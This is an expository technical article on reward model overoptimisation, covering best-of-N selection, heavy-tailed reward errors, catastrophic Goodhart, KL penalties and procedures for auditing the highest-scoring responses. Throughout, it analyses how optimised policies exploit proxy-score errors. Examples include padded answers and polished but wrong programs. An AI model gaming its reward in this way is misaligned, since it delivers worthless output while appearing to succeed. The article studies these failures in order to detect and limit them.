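Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that $V(N)$ can change direction at most once for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose $Q(u)$ equals $u$ over the bottom 99% of scores, drops to 0 for the next 0.99%, and is 1 in the top 0.01%. Average quality is then 0.81 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000. The corresponding theorem in *Whether or Where?* allows for this, because it rules out only the case where $V(N)$ changes direction more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ has a single peak, $V(N)$ has at most one peak too, and a developer can stop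 increasing N as soon as quality stops rising.

Khalaf's team also simulated 60,000 responses to one prompt, with the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. They compared plain best-of-N with a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. Even when the defect affected only the top 5% of responses, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50. The team had to tune the softer rule using true rewards, so a developer would need some trustworthy labels to do the same.

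### Light and heavy tails

The shape of $Q$ near the top depends on how the reward model errs. In the simplest case, the score is the true quality plus a random error unrelated to quality. A very high score can then come from a good response with a moderate error or from a bad response with a larger one. Selection works if good responses increasingly outnumber bad ones as scores rise.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. This table shows how many times more likely a given score is for a good response than for a bad one, under three kinds of error:

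| Score | Gaussian error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | About 13,400 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With Gaussian (bell curve) errors, large errors become rare so quickly that a response scoring 10 is almost certainly good, and more sampling keeps improving the result. With Laplace errors, each increase of 1 in the error reduces its likelihood by the same factor, whether from 4 to 5 or from 9 to 10. The odds that a high-scoring response is good therefore stay at 2.7 to 1, and the share of good responses levels off at 73%.

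Student's t distribution has a heavy tail. An error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is weak evidence of quality. An error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as an error of 100, so the highest-scoring responses are hardly better than average. If best-of-N helps at all in this case, quality must rise at first and then fall back to the average as N grows.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for any bounded quality $R$. Let $p(t)$ be the density of errors of size $t$, and let $\lambda$ be the rate at which it shrinks far out in the tail, the limit of $-\tfrac{d}{dt}\ln p(t)$. As scores rise, the average quality of the top responses approaches

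$$m(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,e^{\lambda R}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]},$$

where the averages are over the policy's own responses. For Gaussian errors $\lambda$ is infinite, and the limit is the highest possible quality. For Laplace errors of scale $b$, $\lambda$ is $1/b$. For heavy-tailed errors $\lambda$ is 0, and the limit is the policy's average quality. The same formula gives the average quality of the optimal policy after training on the true quality with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Under Laplace errors of scale 1, unlimited sampling is therefore worth exactly as much as perfect scores used with $\beta = 1$.

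A higher correlation between score and quality changes how soon quality starts to fall, but not which limit applies. Gui's team simulated selection with N up to 512 at six levels of correlation. Under Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at every correlation level. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, so a developer who tested only up to that point would have missed the eventual return to the average that the theorem implies.

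### When bad responses have larger errors

Real reward models probably make bigger errors on some responses than on others. For example, a model might score correct programs consistently but broken ones erratically, because programs can break in many ways that its training data didn't cover. Such errors can make selection fail even if they are Gaussian and average zero. Gui and colleagues prove that with Gaussian errors of unequal size, the highest scores eventually come from the quality level with the largest errors. If that level is below the policy's average, best-of-N ends up worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations of this kind, quality fell as N grew even though ranking accuracy was 82.8%.

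*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Ranking accuracy measures how often a correct response outscores an incorrect one, and going from one response to two helps only if it exceeds one half. At large N, the outcome depends on which group's scores have the thicker upper tail.

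For Gaussian scores, let correct responses have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and incorrect ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ Gaussian scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the two maxima are equal at

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose correct responses average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones average 0:

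| Standard deviation of incorrect responses | Ranking accuracy | Crossover $n^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 92.1% | None |
| 1.25 | 89.4% | About 80 trillion |
| 1.50 | 86.6% | 2,981 |
| 2.00 | 81.4% | 7 |

Raising the standard deviation from 1.25 to 1.5 lowers ranking accuracy by less than 3 points, but it reduces the crossover from more samples than anyone will ever draw to a number that a determined developer might.

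Yano and colleagues warn that $n^*$ is a rough scale, not the best value of N. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and half of the responses correct, numerical integration gives a peak near N = 25, where selection picks a correct response about 87% of the time. That rate falls to about 72% by the crossover at N = 2,981, and shortly before N = 50,000 it drops below 50%, which is worse than taking one response at random.

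The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the true gap between the standard deviations were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the crossover would move to about 268,000, and if the gap were 0.6, it would move to about 260. The developer would have to estimate the gap mostly from ordinary responses, and then assume that the scores stay Gaussian far beyond them. The formula shows how a reward model can fail, but it isn't a safe way to set N.

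### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Reinforcement learning can make rare responses common. The exact solution of the training objective multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score. If a response starts with a probability of one in a million and all the others share one score, it becomes as likely as the rest combined when its score is higher by $\beta \ln 10^6$, or about $13.8\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, that is 0.7 points. A finite run may never reach this solution, because the policy has to produce the response before the optimiser can reinforce it. This is why errors on rare responses have little effect early in training, as Shang's team found.

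Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this works. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

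*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ sets the size of the gain. Those responses score at least $t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average. As $t$ rises, they still add at least $c$, but the policy departs from the reference less often.

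For example, suppose a share $1/t^2$ of responses score above $t$, for any $t$ above 1, so the average score is 2. If a policy gives responses scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 instead of one time in a million, its average score is about 22 and its divergence is only 0.08 nats. If it instead gives responses scoring above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the average is the same and the divergence is 0.001 nats. With Gaussian scores and a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

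If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof doesn't assume that error and quality are independent, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not reach one. They think that under an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence will more likely grow together, which may also raise quality. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed value. They argue informally that the policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme, and may give up quality to do so.

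Capping the scores prevents the problem, since a bounded score can't be heavy-tailed. But a cap can introduce a new error where extreme values are real. If developers cap how much a loss can lower a stock-trading agent's reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss that reaches the cap to a ruinous one.

The same paper has a more reassuring theorem for light tails. If error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The result can fail without independence, as a counterexample in the paper shows. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right except on middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every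 level of quality, yet a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling response as from an excellent one. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses approaches 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but with Gaussian errors the highest scores come mostly from the best of the middling responses. The paper's conclusion still holds, because quality stops improving.

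Dependence between quality and error doesn't always do this much harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study quality and errors that are jointly Gaussian and may be correlated. As long as quality varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps raising quality. For example, if the two are uncorrelated and quality has twice the variance, about two-thirds of a very high score is quality. The correlation between score and quality among the selected responses still falls towards zero, so a developer who checked only that correlation would wrongly conclude that selection had stopped raising quality.

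In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, low-quality responses get the largest errors. With one choice of parameters, average quality is 1 overall but only about 0.003 among responses that score above 20, and it falls further towards the minimum of 0 as that threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes this strong form of the law, where further optimisation does harm, from a weak form, where it achieves nothing.

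The assumption that errors are independent of quality is probably the less realistic one. Kwa's team found that the scores of two open reward models looked roughly light-tailed, but other researchers have seen quality fall during training on such models. The team suspects that errors and quality are related, perhaps because responses with large errors have features that people dislike.

### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

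Two reward models can make the same number of ranking errors and train very different policies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this with a simplified model. They assume that true quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 under the reference policy, and that the score depends only on quality and is spread in the same way. The reward model can then put quality levels in the wrong order but can't add noise. Let $f^{-1}(u)$ be the true quality of responses that score $u$. The optimal policy's average quality, which is also its win rate against the reference, is a weighted average of these values:

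$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}.$$

The weights $w(u)$ favour the highest scores, and the smaller $\beta$ is, the more they do so. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$. These are the win rates for a correct reward model and for three that reverse the order of some responses:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Best 10% reversed |
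|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 nats | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 nats | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% | 89.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 nats | 99.0% | 99.0% | 51.0% | 91.0% |

Reversing either half misranks a quarter of all pairs, so both reward models have a ranking accuracy of 75%. At $\beta = 0.01$, training against one gives a nearly optimal policy, while training against the other gives a policy barely better than the reference.

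Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is enough, but in their model this holds only if bad responses also stay out of the top scores. Reversing the order of the best 10% does limited damage because every response in that group is good. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the win rate approaches 90%, since the top scores go to responses at the 90th percentile of quality. In the opening example, worthless responses have the highest scores. With the same weights and $\beta = 0.001$, the policy in that example gives a worthless response 63% of the time, at a divergence of 5.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 has the same failure rate and divergence.

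The team also tested the idea in training, where it had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and refine them by comparing pairs of responses. On general prompts, a policy trained with rubrics refined on one pair from a good model beat a fixed opponent 33.5% of the time. The win rate was 36.8% with one pair from a stronger model and 39.7% with four varied pairs from strong models. This fits the theory, but responses from stronger models may also have given GPT-4.1 better ideas for criteria in general. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so the results don't show that people would agree.

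*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model's average error on test data with the regret of the resulting policy, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best possible policy. A low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which the error is that low and the regret is still high. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't remove the problem.

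A simple calculation shows why both statements hold. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and every response has a probability of at least $p$ in the test data, the error on any one response is at most $\varepsilon/p$, and so is the regret. With ten equally likely responses and an average error of 0.001, regret is at most 0.01. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, so at least one of them has a probability below $10^{-450}$, and no achievable test error makes $\varepsilon/p$ small.

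### Why related measures part at the extremes

A milder version of this problem affects any two measures that are closely but imperfectly related. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why the highest value of one seldom goes with the highest value of the other. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but Lewis points out that thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, makes the same point with grip strength and arm strength. The person with the strongest arm has a strong grip, but a few people have a stronger grip.

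The tallest man is unlikely to be the best basketball player, mostly because many more men are almost as tall. In a normal distribution, for every man more than four standard deviations above average height, about 42 are between three and four. Skill, speed and health also matter in basketball, and the best combination of them is more likely to occur among the 42 than in the one. Height is therefore a poor guide to who is best, though the tallest man is still likely to be a better player than a man of average height.

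David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, one of four ways in which a proxy can fail under optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to handle, because someone who knows the size of the errors can discount high scores accordingly. Discounting corrects the estimate of how good the selected response is, but it changes which response best-of-N selects only if the discount differs between responses.

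In extremal Goodhart, the relationship changes outside the range where people observed it, as in the opening example. *Embedded Agency* compares the two to interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they tend to come with little warning.

The other two kinds involve someone or something acting on the proxy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as changing a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If better answers in the training data happened to be longer, padding an answer raises its score without improving it. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy on purpose, as the cleaner did with the air freshener. A policy in training can produce the same result without intending to, because the optimiser reinforces whatever raised the score.

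### Values that agree on ordinary cases

Alexander extends the argument from measurements to values. Happiness combines several things that usually go together, such as positive emotions, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning. People who weight these differently will agree that someone with good friends and enjoyable work is happier than someone lonely and in constant pain, but they may disagree about someone who feels intense pleasure all day from a drug and does nothing else.

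Suppose one scorer measures pleasure and another measures whether people get what they want. Both could match every label in a set of clear cases, so the set can't show which of them fits what the judges care about. But someone who maximised the first score might give everyone a drug that causes pleasure, while someone who maximised the second might persuade people to want less. Adding more clear cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal this difference, because the scorers agree on those. To tell the scorers apart, the test set would have to include cases where they disagree.

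The comparison with reward models is only partly apt. When a reward model gives its highest score to gibberish, anyone who reads the response can give the right answer. The difficulty is finding such responses before optimisation produces them. With the drug, everyone can know all the facts and still disagree about whether the person is happy. Their earlier agreement may never have settled what "happy" means in such a case, so there may be no right answer to check a scorer against.

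"Extreme" also means different things in the two settings. A response in the top 0.1% of scores may be an ordinary answer to a cooking question, with a quirk of wording that the reward model overrates. People's values don't conflict over that answer, and experts can label it. But responses to a request for advice about how everyone should live might get only middling scores and still raise questions that careful judges disagree on.

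## Checking the highest-scoring responses

A random test set contains very few of the responses that best-of-N would return. To get 200 labelled responses from the top 1% of scores by sampling at random, people would have to label about 20,000. Scoring is much cheaper than labelling, so a developer can instead draw 100 responses to each of 200 prompts, score all 20,000, and have people label only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which is the one best-of-100 would return.

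### The procedure

1. Collect several hundred prompts from real use. Draw many responses to each from the policy that the reward model will serve, at least as many as the largest N under consideration.
2. Score every response, using the same input format as in real use, and rank the responses to each prompt.
3. Have people label the top-ranked responses and a random sample of the rest, mixed together so that judges can't tell which is which. Give them time and some way to check facts, since persuasive errors tend to collect at the top.
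4. Subtract the average quality of the random sample from the average quality of the top responses. The result is the tail excess. If it is negative, picking a response at random would be better than picking a high-scoring one.
5. Using half of the prompts, find the value of N with the highest average quality and make it the provisional limit.
6. On the other half, compare quality at that limit with quality at the largest N. Keep the limit only if it still helps.

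The tail excess can be positive even when increasing N has lowered quality. In the earlier example where one response in a thousand was worthless, average quality was 0.50 for a random response, 0.94 for best-of-31 and 0.77 for best-of-256. The tail excess at best-of-256 is positive because 0.77 is well above 0.50, so the developer needs labels at several values of N to detect the drop from 0.94.

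Most of these labels can be reused. Suppose the developer draws 64 responses per prompt. The first is the random sample, and the highest-scoring responses among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64 are what best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 would return. Each time the sample grows fourfold, the response selected from the smaller sample has a one in four chance of also scoring highest in the larger one, in which case no new label is needed. The developer therefore needs an average of 3.25 labels per prompt, or 2,600 for 800 prompts.

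Splitting the prompts guards against overestimating a result because it was picked as the best of several noisy ones. With 400 prompts in each half, about half of the responses acceptable, and independent errors, the best-looking of four equally good values of N would appear about 2.6 percentage points better than it is.

When a program can label every response, a developer can work out the result for every N from a single pool. With $K$ responses per prompt, let $q_j$ be the average quality of those ranked $j$ from the bottom, and let $F_N(j) = \binom{j}{N}/\binom{K}{N}$ be the probability that N responses drawn from the pool all rank $j$ or lower (zero if $j$ is less than N). The expected quality of best-of-N is

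$$\hat V(N) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\,\big[F_N(j) - F_N(j-1)\big],$$

where the bracket is the probability that the best of the N responses is the one ranked $j$. Suppose there are four responses per prompt and their average qualities, from the lowest rank to the highest, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. Then quality is 0.475 at N = 1, 0.517 at N = 2, 0.475 at N = 3 and 0.4 at N = 4, so the limit should be 2.

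### How many labels are enough

If about half of the responses are acceptable and $n$ labels go to each group, the difference between the two groups has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

With 400 labels in each group, the margin of error is 6.9 points, so a 5-point deficit among the top responses would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. With 800, the margin is 4.9 points, just small enough to detect the deficit, but a developer would still miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires nearly 1,600 labels in each group.

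These figures assume independent labels, but responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, labelling the top four responses to each of 100 prompts gives an average only as precise as 160 independent labels would. It is better to label just the top response to each of 400 prompts.

The same dependence makes the estimate more precise when the developer compares a top response with a random response to the same prompt, because the prompt's difficulty affects both. With 400 such pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error falls from 6.9 to 4.9 points, the same reduction as doubling the number of labels. Judges can also compare the two responses side by side, and a win rate below 50% for the top response is then the warning sign.

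### An audit of thirteen reward models

Gui and colleagues did this kind of audit with public data from the PPE benchmark. The data covers competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and precise instructions. Each of these five tasks has about 500 prompts, with 32 responses per prompt written by four language models. Thirteen reward models had scored the responses, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. Automatic checks labelled the responses, so the results concern correctness and not human judgement.

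For each combination, the team calculated the tail excess from the top four of the 32 responses. The excess was positive in 59 of the 65 combinations. All six exceptions came from MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess, points | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32, points | Gain from a limit on held-out prompts, points (95% interval) |
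|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |

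The team used a more cautious rule than the procedure above, setting a limit only if the tail excess was negative on one half of the prompts and otherwise keeping N = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Compared with always using N = 32, the limits raised correctness by 9.2 points on average across these six combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. After the team corrected for multiple tests, the gains for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were no longer statistically significant.

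For four of the six, the best N was 1, so the right response is to stop using that reward model to choose programs. A softer selection rule, similar to the one Khalaf's team simulated, did about as well as the limits, gaining 9.2 points on the same six.

As a control, the team included a scorer that always preferred the longer response. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the audit can detect a bad scorer on tasks other than programming.

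The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Performance fell by 1.1 points with the Llama programs and 17.8 with the Claude programs when N rose from its best value to 32. The other five reward models also had positive excesses for some policies and negative ones for others. An audit on one policy's responses is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model will do on another's, and pooling several policies can hide a severe failure.

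The high-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to run without syntax errors, document the function and come with an explanation. Fewer of them included worked examples or tests. These are only associations, because the team didn't edit the programs to see which features raised the scores.

### Would ordinary accuracy have been enough?

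Gui and colleagues also tested whether tail excess on one half of the prompts predicted where a limit would help on the other half. A limit clearly helped in 9 of the 130 tests, 8 on MBPP+ and 1 on the science questions. Tail excess predicted these with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy. Across the 1,089 pairings of one of these 9 tests with one of the other 121, tail excess gave the wrong order in about 19 and ranking accuracy in about 30. This difference could easily be due to chance.

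The table shows why there was a near-tie. Four of the six reward models ranked programs less accurately than chance, and the other two did only slightly better. The errors extended through most of the score range, so a developer who had measured ranking accuracy on MBPP+ would have rejected all six models without looking at their top scores.

Ordinary accuracy can therefore warn of such failures in practice, so the strong version of the claim is wrong, as the team acknowledges. Errors confined to a small fraction of responses at the top of the score range would still barely change accuracy, but this data was unlikely to reveal them. A defect in one response in a thousand would spoil only about 3% of best-of-32 selections, and the intervals in the table extend 3 to 4 points either way. The reward models were also all public by late 2024, and newer ones may fail on a narrower range of responses.

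A second experiment by the same team went deeper, with 256 answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 500 competition maths problems. These are the results for a reward model from the Tulu 3 project, with the same answers presented in four ways:

| What the reward model received | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess in the top 1%, points | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 256, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
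| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, within chance |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, within chance |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, within chance |

The missing question can't fully explain the failure in the second row, because a placeholder in its position removed most of the harm. When the team sent the answer alone, it also put the answer in the reward model's slot for the user's message. A developer could make that mistake by accident, so the audit should use the exact input format the developer plans to use.

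Accuracy is a less reliable guide to the quality of the highest-scoring responses. On easier maths problems, the same reward model was only 56.9% accurate when given the answer alone, but response quality had not clearly fallen by N = 256. Quality did not clearly fall with any of the four reward models in the experiment when they received the question and answer properly.

It makes sense to first measure ranking accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own responses in each domain, because this is enough to expose a broad failure. The audit of top responses is for reward models that pass this check, and for choosing N.

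### Tests that need only the scores

Labels are the main expense, so a test that used only the scores would be attractive. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the shape of the scores for each prompt to decide how strongly to favour the top ones. They put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, sort them from the highest, $r_{(1)}$, downwards, and apply the Hill estimator, a standard statistical measure of tails, to the top $K$:

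$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}.$$

If the top three scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 and the fourth is 0.80, the estimate is 1.46. If the top three are 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82 and the fourth is again 0.80, it is 0.19. A high value means that many responses have scores close to the maximum. The method then gives each response a weight that depends on its score $r$, and draws one response at random according to the weights:

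$$w(r) = \Big[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}, \qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much scores count in general, and $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate across prompts. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weights become exponential. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a response scoring 0.9 is then 55 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5, compared with only 1.7 times at $\alpha = 2$. The method therefore favours high-scoring responses more strongly when high scores are rare than when they are common.

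Hsu and colleagues tested an adaptive method with three small policies and four reward models on maths and multiple-choice questions. Under plain best-of-N, accuracy typically rose and then fell as N grew towards 1,024, while a rule that was always cautious stopped improving early. The adaptive method avoided the fall and reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule. These tests went well beyond the 32 responses per prompt in Gui's public data, and the losses on maths show that programming isn't the only domain at risk.

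The method still needs some labels to choose $\lambda$ and check its other settings, and its tail estimates are noisy when N is below about 50. More fundamentally, the Hill estimate doesn't measure the reward model's average error, which the method's theory includes as a separate quantity.

Kwa and colleagues used the shape of the scores to test whether reward models have the heavy-tailed errors that are a problem according to their theorem. (In their paper a heavy tail means that extremely high scores are fairly common, whereas in *Best-of-Tails* it means that many scores are close to a fixed maximum.) They had a small reward model and Starling-7B score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and had Starling-7B also score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on the random strings and Starling-7B's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly Gaussian. Starling-7B's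 scores on the random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could have come from a heavy tail.

Because sampling seldom reaches the extremes, the team also ran an automatic search for token sequences that Starling-7B would score highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the policy would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the original, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. (The paper gives 0.026, but 1% of the difference is 0.019.) For the same divergence, a developer could keep only the top one in 600,000 or so of the policy's ordinary responses, which would raise the score far more. So the search didn't find the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires, though a stronger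 search might.

Roughly Gaussian scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, as Kwa's team argues. They don't show that high scores are deserved. Suppose 10 of a policy's 1,000 responses score above 5. In one case 9 of the 10 are correct, and in another only 1 is, with the other correct responses further down. The histogram of scores is identical. If a share $\mu$ of all responses is correct, the odds that a response with score $s$ is correct are

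$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\times\frac{p_1(s)}{p_0(s)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the score densities of correct and incorrect responses. Unlabelled scores reveal only the mixture $\mu p_1 + (1-\mu)p_0$, and many different pairs of densities give the same mixture.

Starling-7B's scores on written text looked harmless to Kwa's team, but the model had the worst tail excess in the table of programming results above. The two findings don't conflict, because the texts were different, but a developer who relied on the first would have had no warning of the second. In the same audit, Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit would help, but the AUC was 0.355, no better than guessing.

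### Going beyond the sample

No finite audit can certify a reward model for a larger N, because a defect can be too rare to appear in the audit. Suppose someone corrupts a well-behaved reward model's scores on a random one in a million responses. The top-scoring response in a sample of 1,000 will still be the same at least 99.9% of the time. But if the corrupted scores have a heavy tail, the quality of the top-scoring response eventually falls back to the policy's average as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove that this happens however rare the corruption is.

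Pooling results across prompts helps if a defect is equally likely on every prompt. Suppose judges read the top response out of 100 for each of 1,000 prompts and find none that is worthless. If the reward model always gives a certain kind of worthless response the highest score, then none of the 100,000 responses is of that kind. By the rule of three, such responses could still make up as many as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, best-of-10,000 would return one on 26% of prompts, and best-of-100,000 on 95%. This is also a reason to count worthless responses separately from the average rating. If 1% of the top responses out of 100 are worthless, the average barely changes, but by the same calculation best-of-10,000 would return a worthless response on 63% of prompts.

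Other methods extrapolate from a trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a harmful response, using a much smaller test. For each test prompt they measure the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour. They then take the ten highest probabilities and fit the curve

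$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $C$ and $k$ come from the fit. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the highest probability is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. A curve through those two points puts the worst of 10,000 prompts at 4.6% and the worst of 100,000 at 13%.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a log scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability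 would exceed one half.

A developer with an automatic check or plenty of labels could apply this method to worthless responses that score above some threshold. But the forecast covers more prompts, not a larger N, and it assumes that the new prompts resemble the old ones. The team didn't test forecasts when the kind of prompt changed. The method also doesn't cover a policy that changes during training.

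Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which a rare event is common, then weights each occurrence to correct for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the developer samples from a distribution that produces it 10% of the time. If each occurrence is 100,000 times more likely than under the original distribution, it counts as one hundred-thousandth of an occurrence. A thousand samples would contain about 100 occurrences, giving an estimate of one in a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling, along with other methods, on models with one to four layers. The researchers estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model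 only 65,536 times, and the researchers found the true values by running it more than 4 billion times.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it has to find examples of the event. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need any. It splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every other, so that 65,536 samples yield over 4 billion artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that it can be biased, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent unless the activations are jointly Gaussian.

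One of Wu and Hilton's altered distributions multiplies each input's original probability by an exponential of a score, which is also the form of the optimal policy in RLHF. A developer could therefore sample responses from a policy partly trained against the reward model, label them, and weight each one by its probability under the original policy divided by its probability under the trained one. But with long responses, a few very large weights can dominate the average and make it useless. Wu and Hilton tested only single tokens and very small models, so there is no evidence yet that the estimates would be accurate for whole responses.

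### Telling very good responses apart

A reward model whose top responses are all good can pass the audit and still rank them in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues worked on this problem with rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria, which often give two strong responses the same score because both meet every criterion. In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compares the two responses that score highest under that rubric, identifies how they differ, and adds or sharpens criteria to reflect that. The cycle can repeat with the new top two. In one example, two responses to a medical question about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response should call for urgent imaging, which only one of them did.

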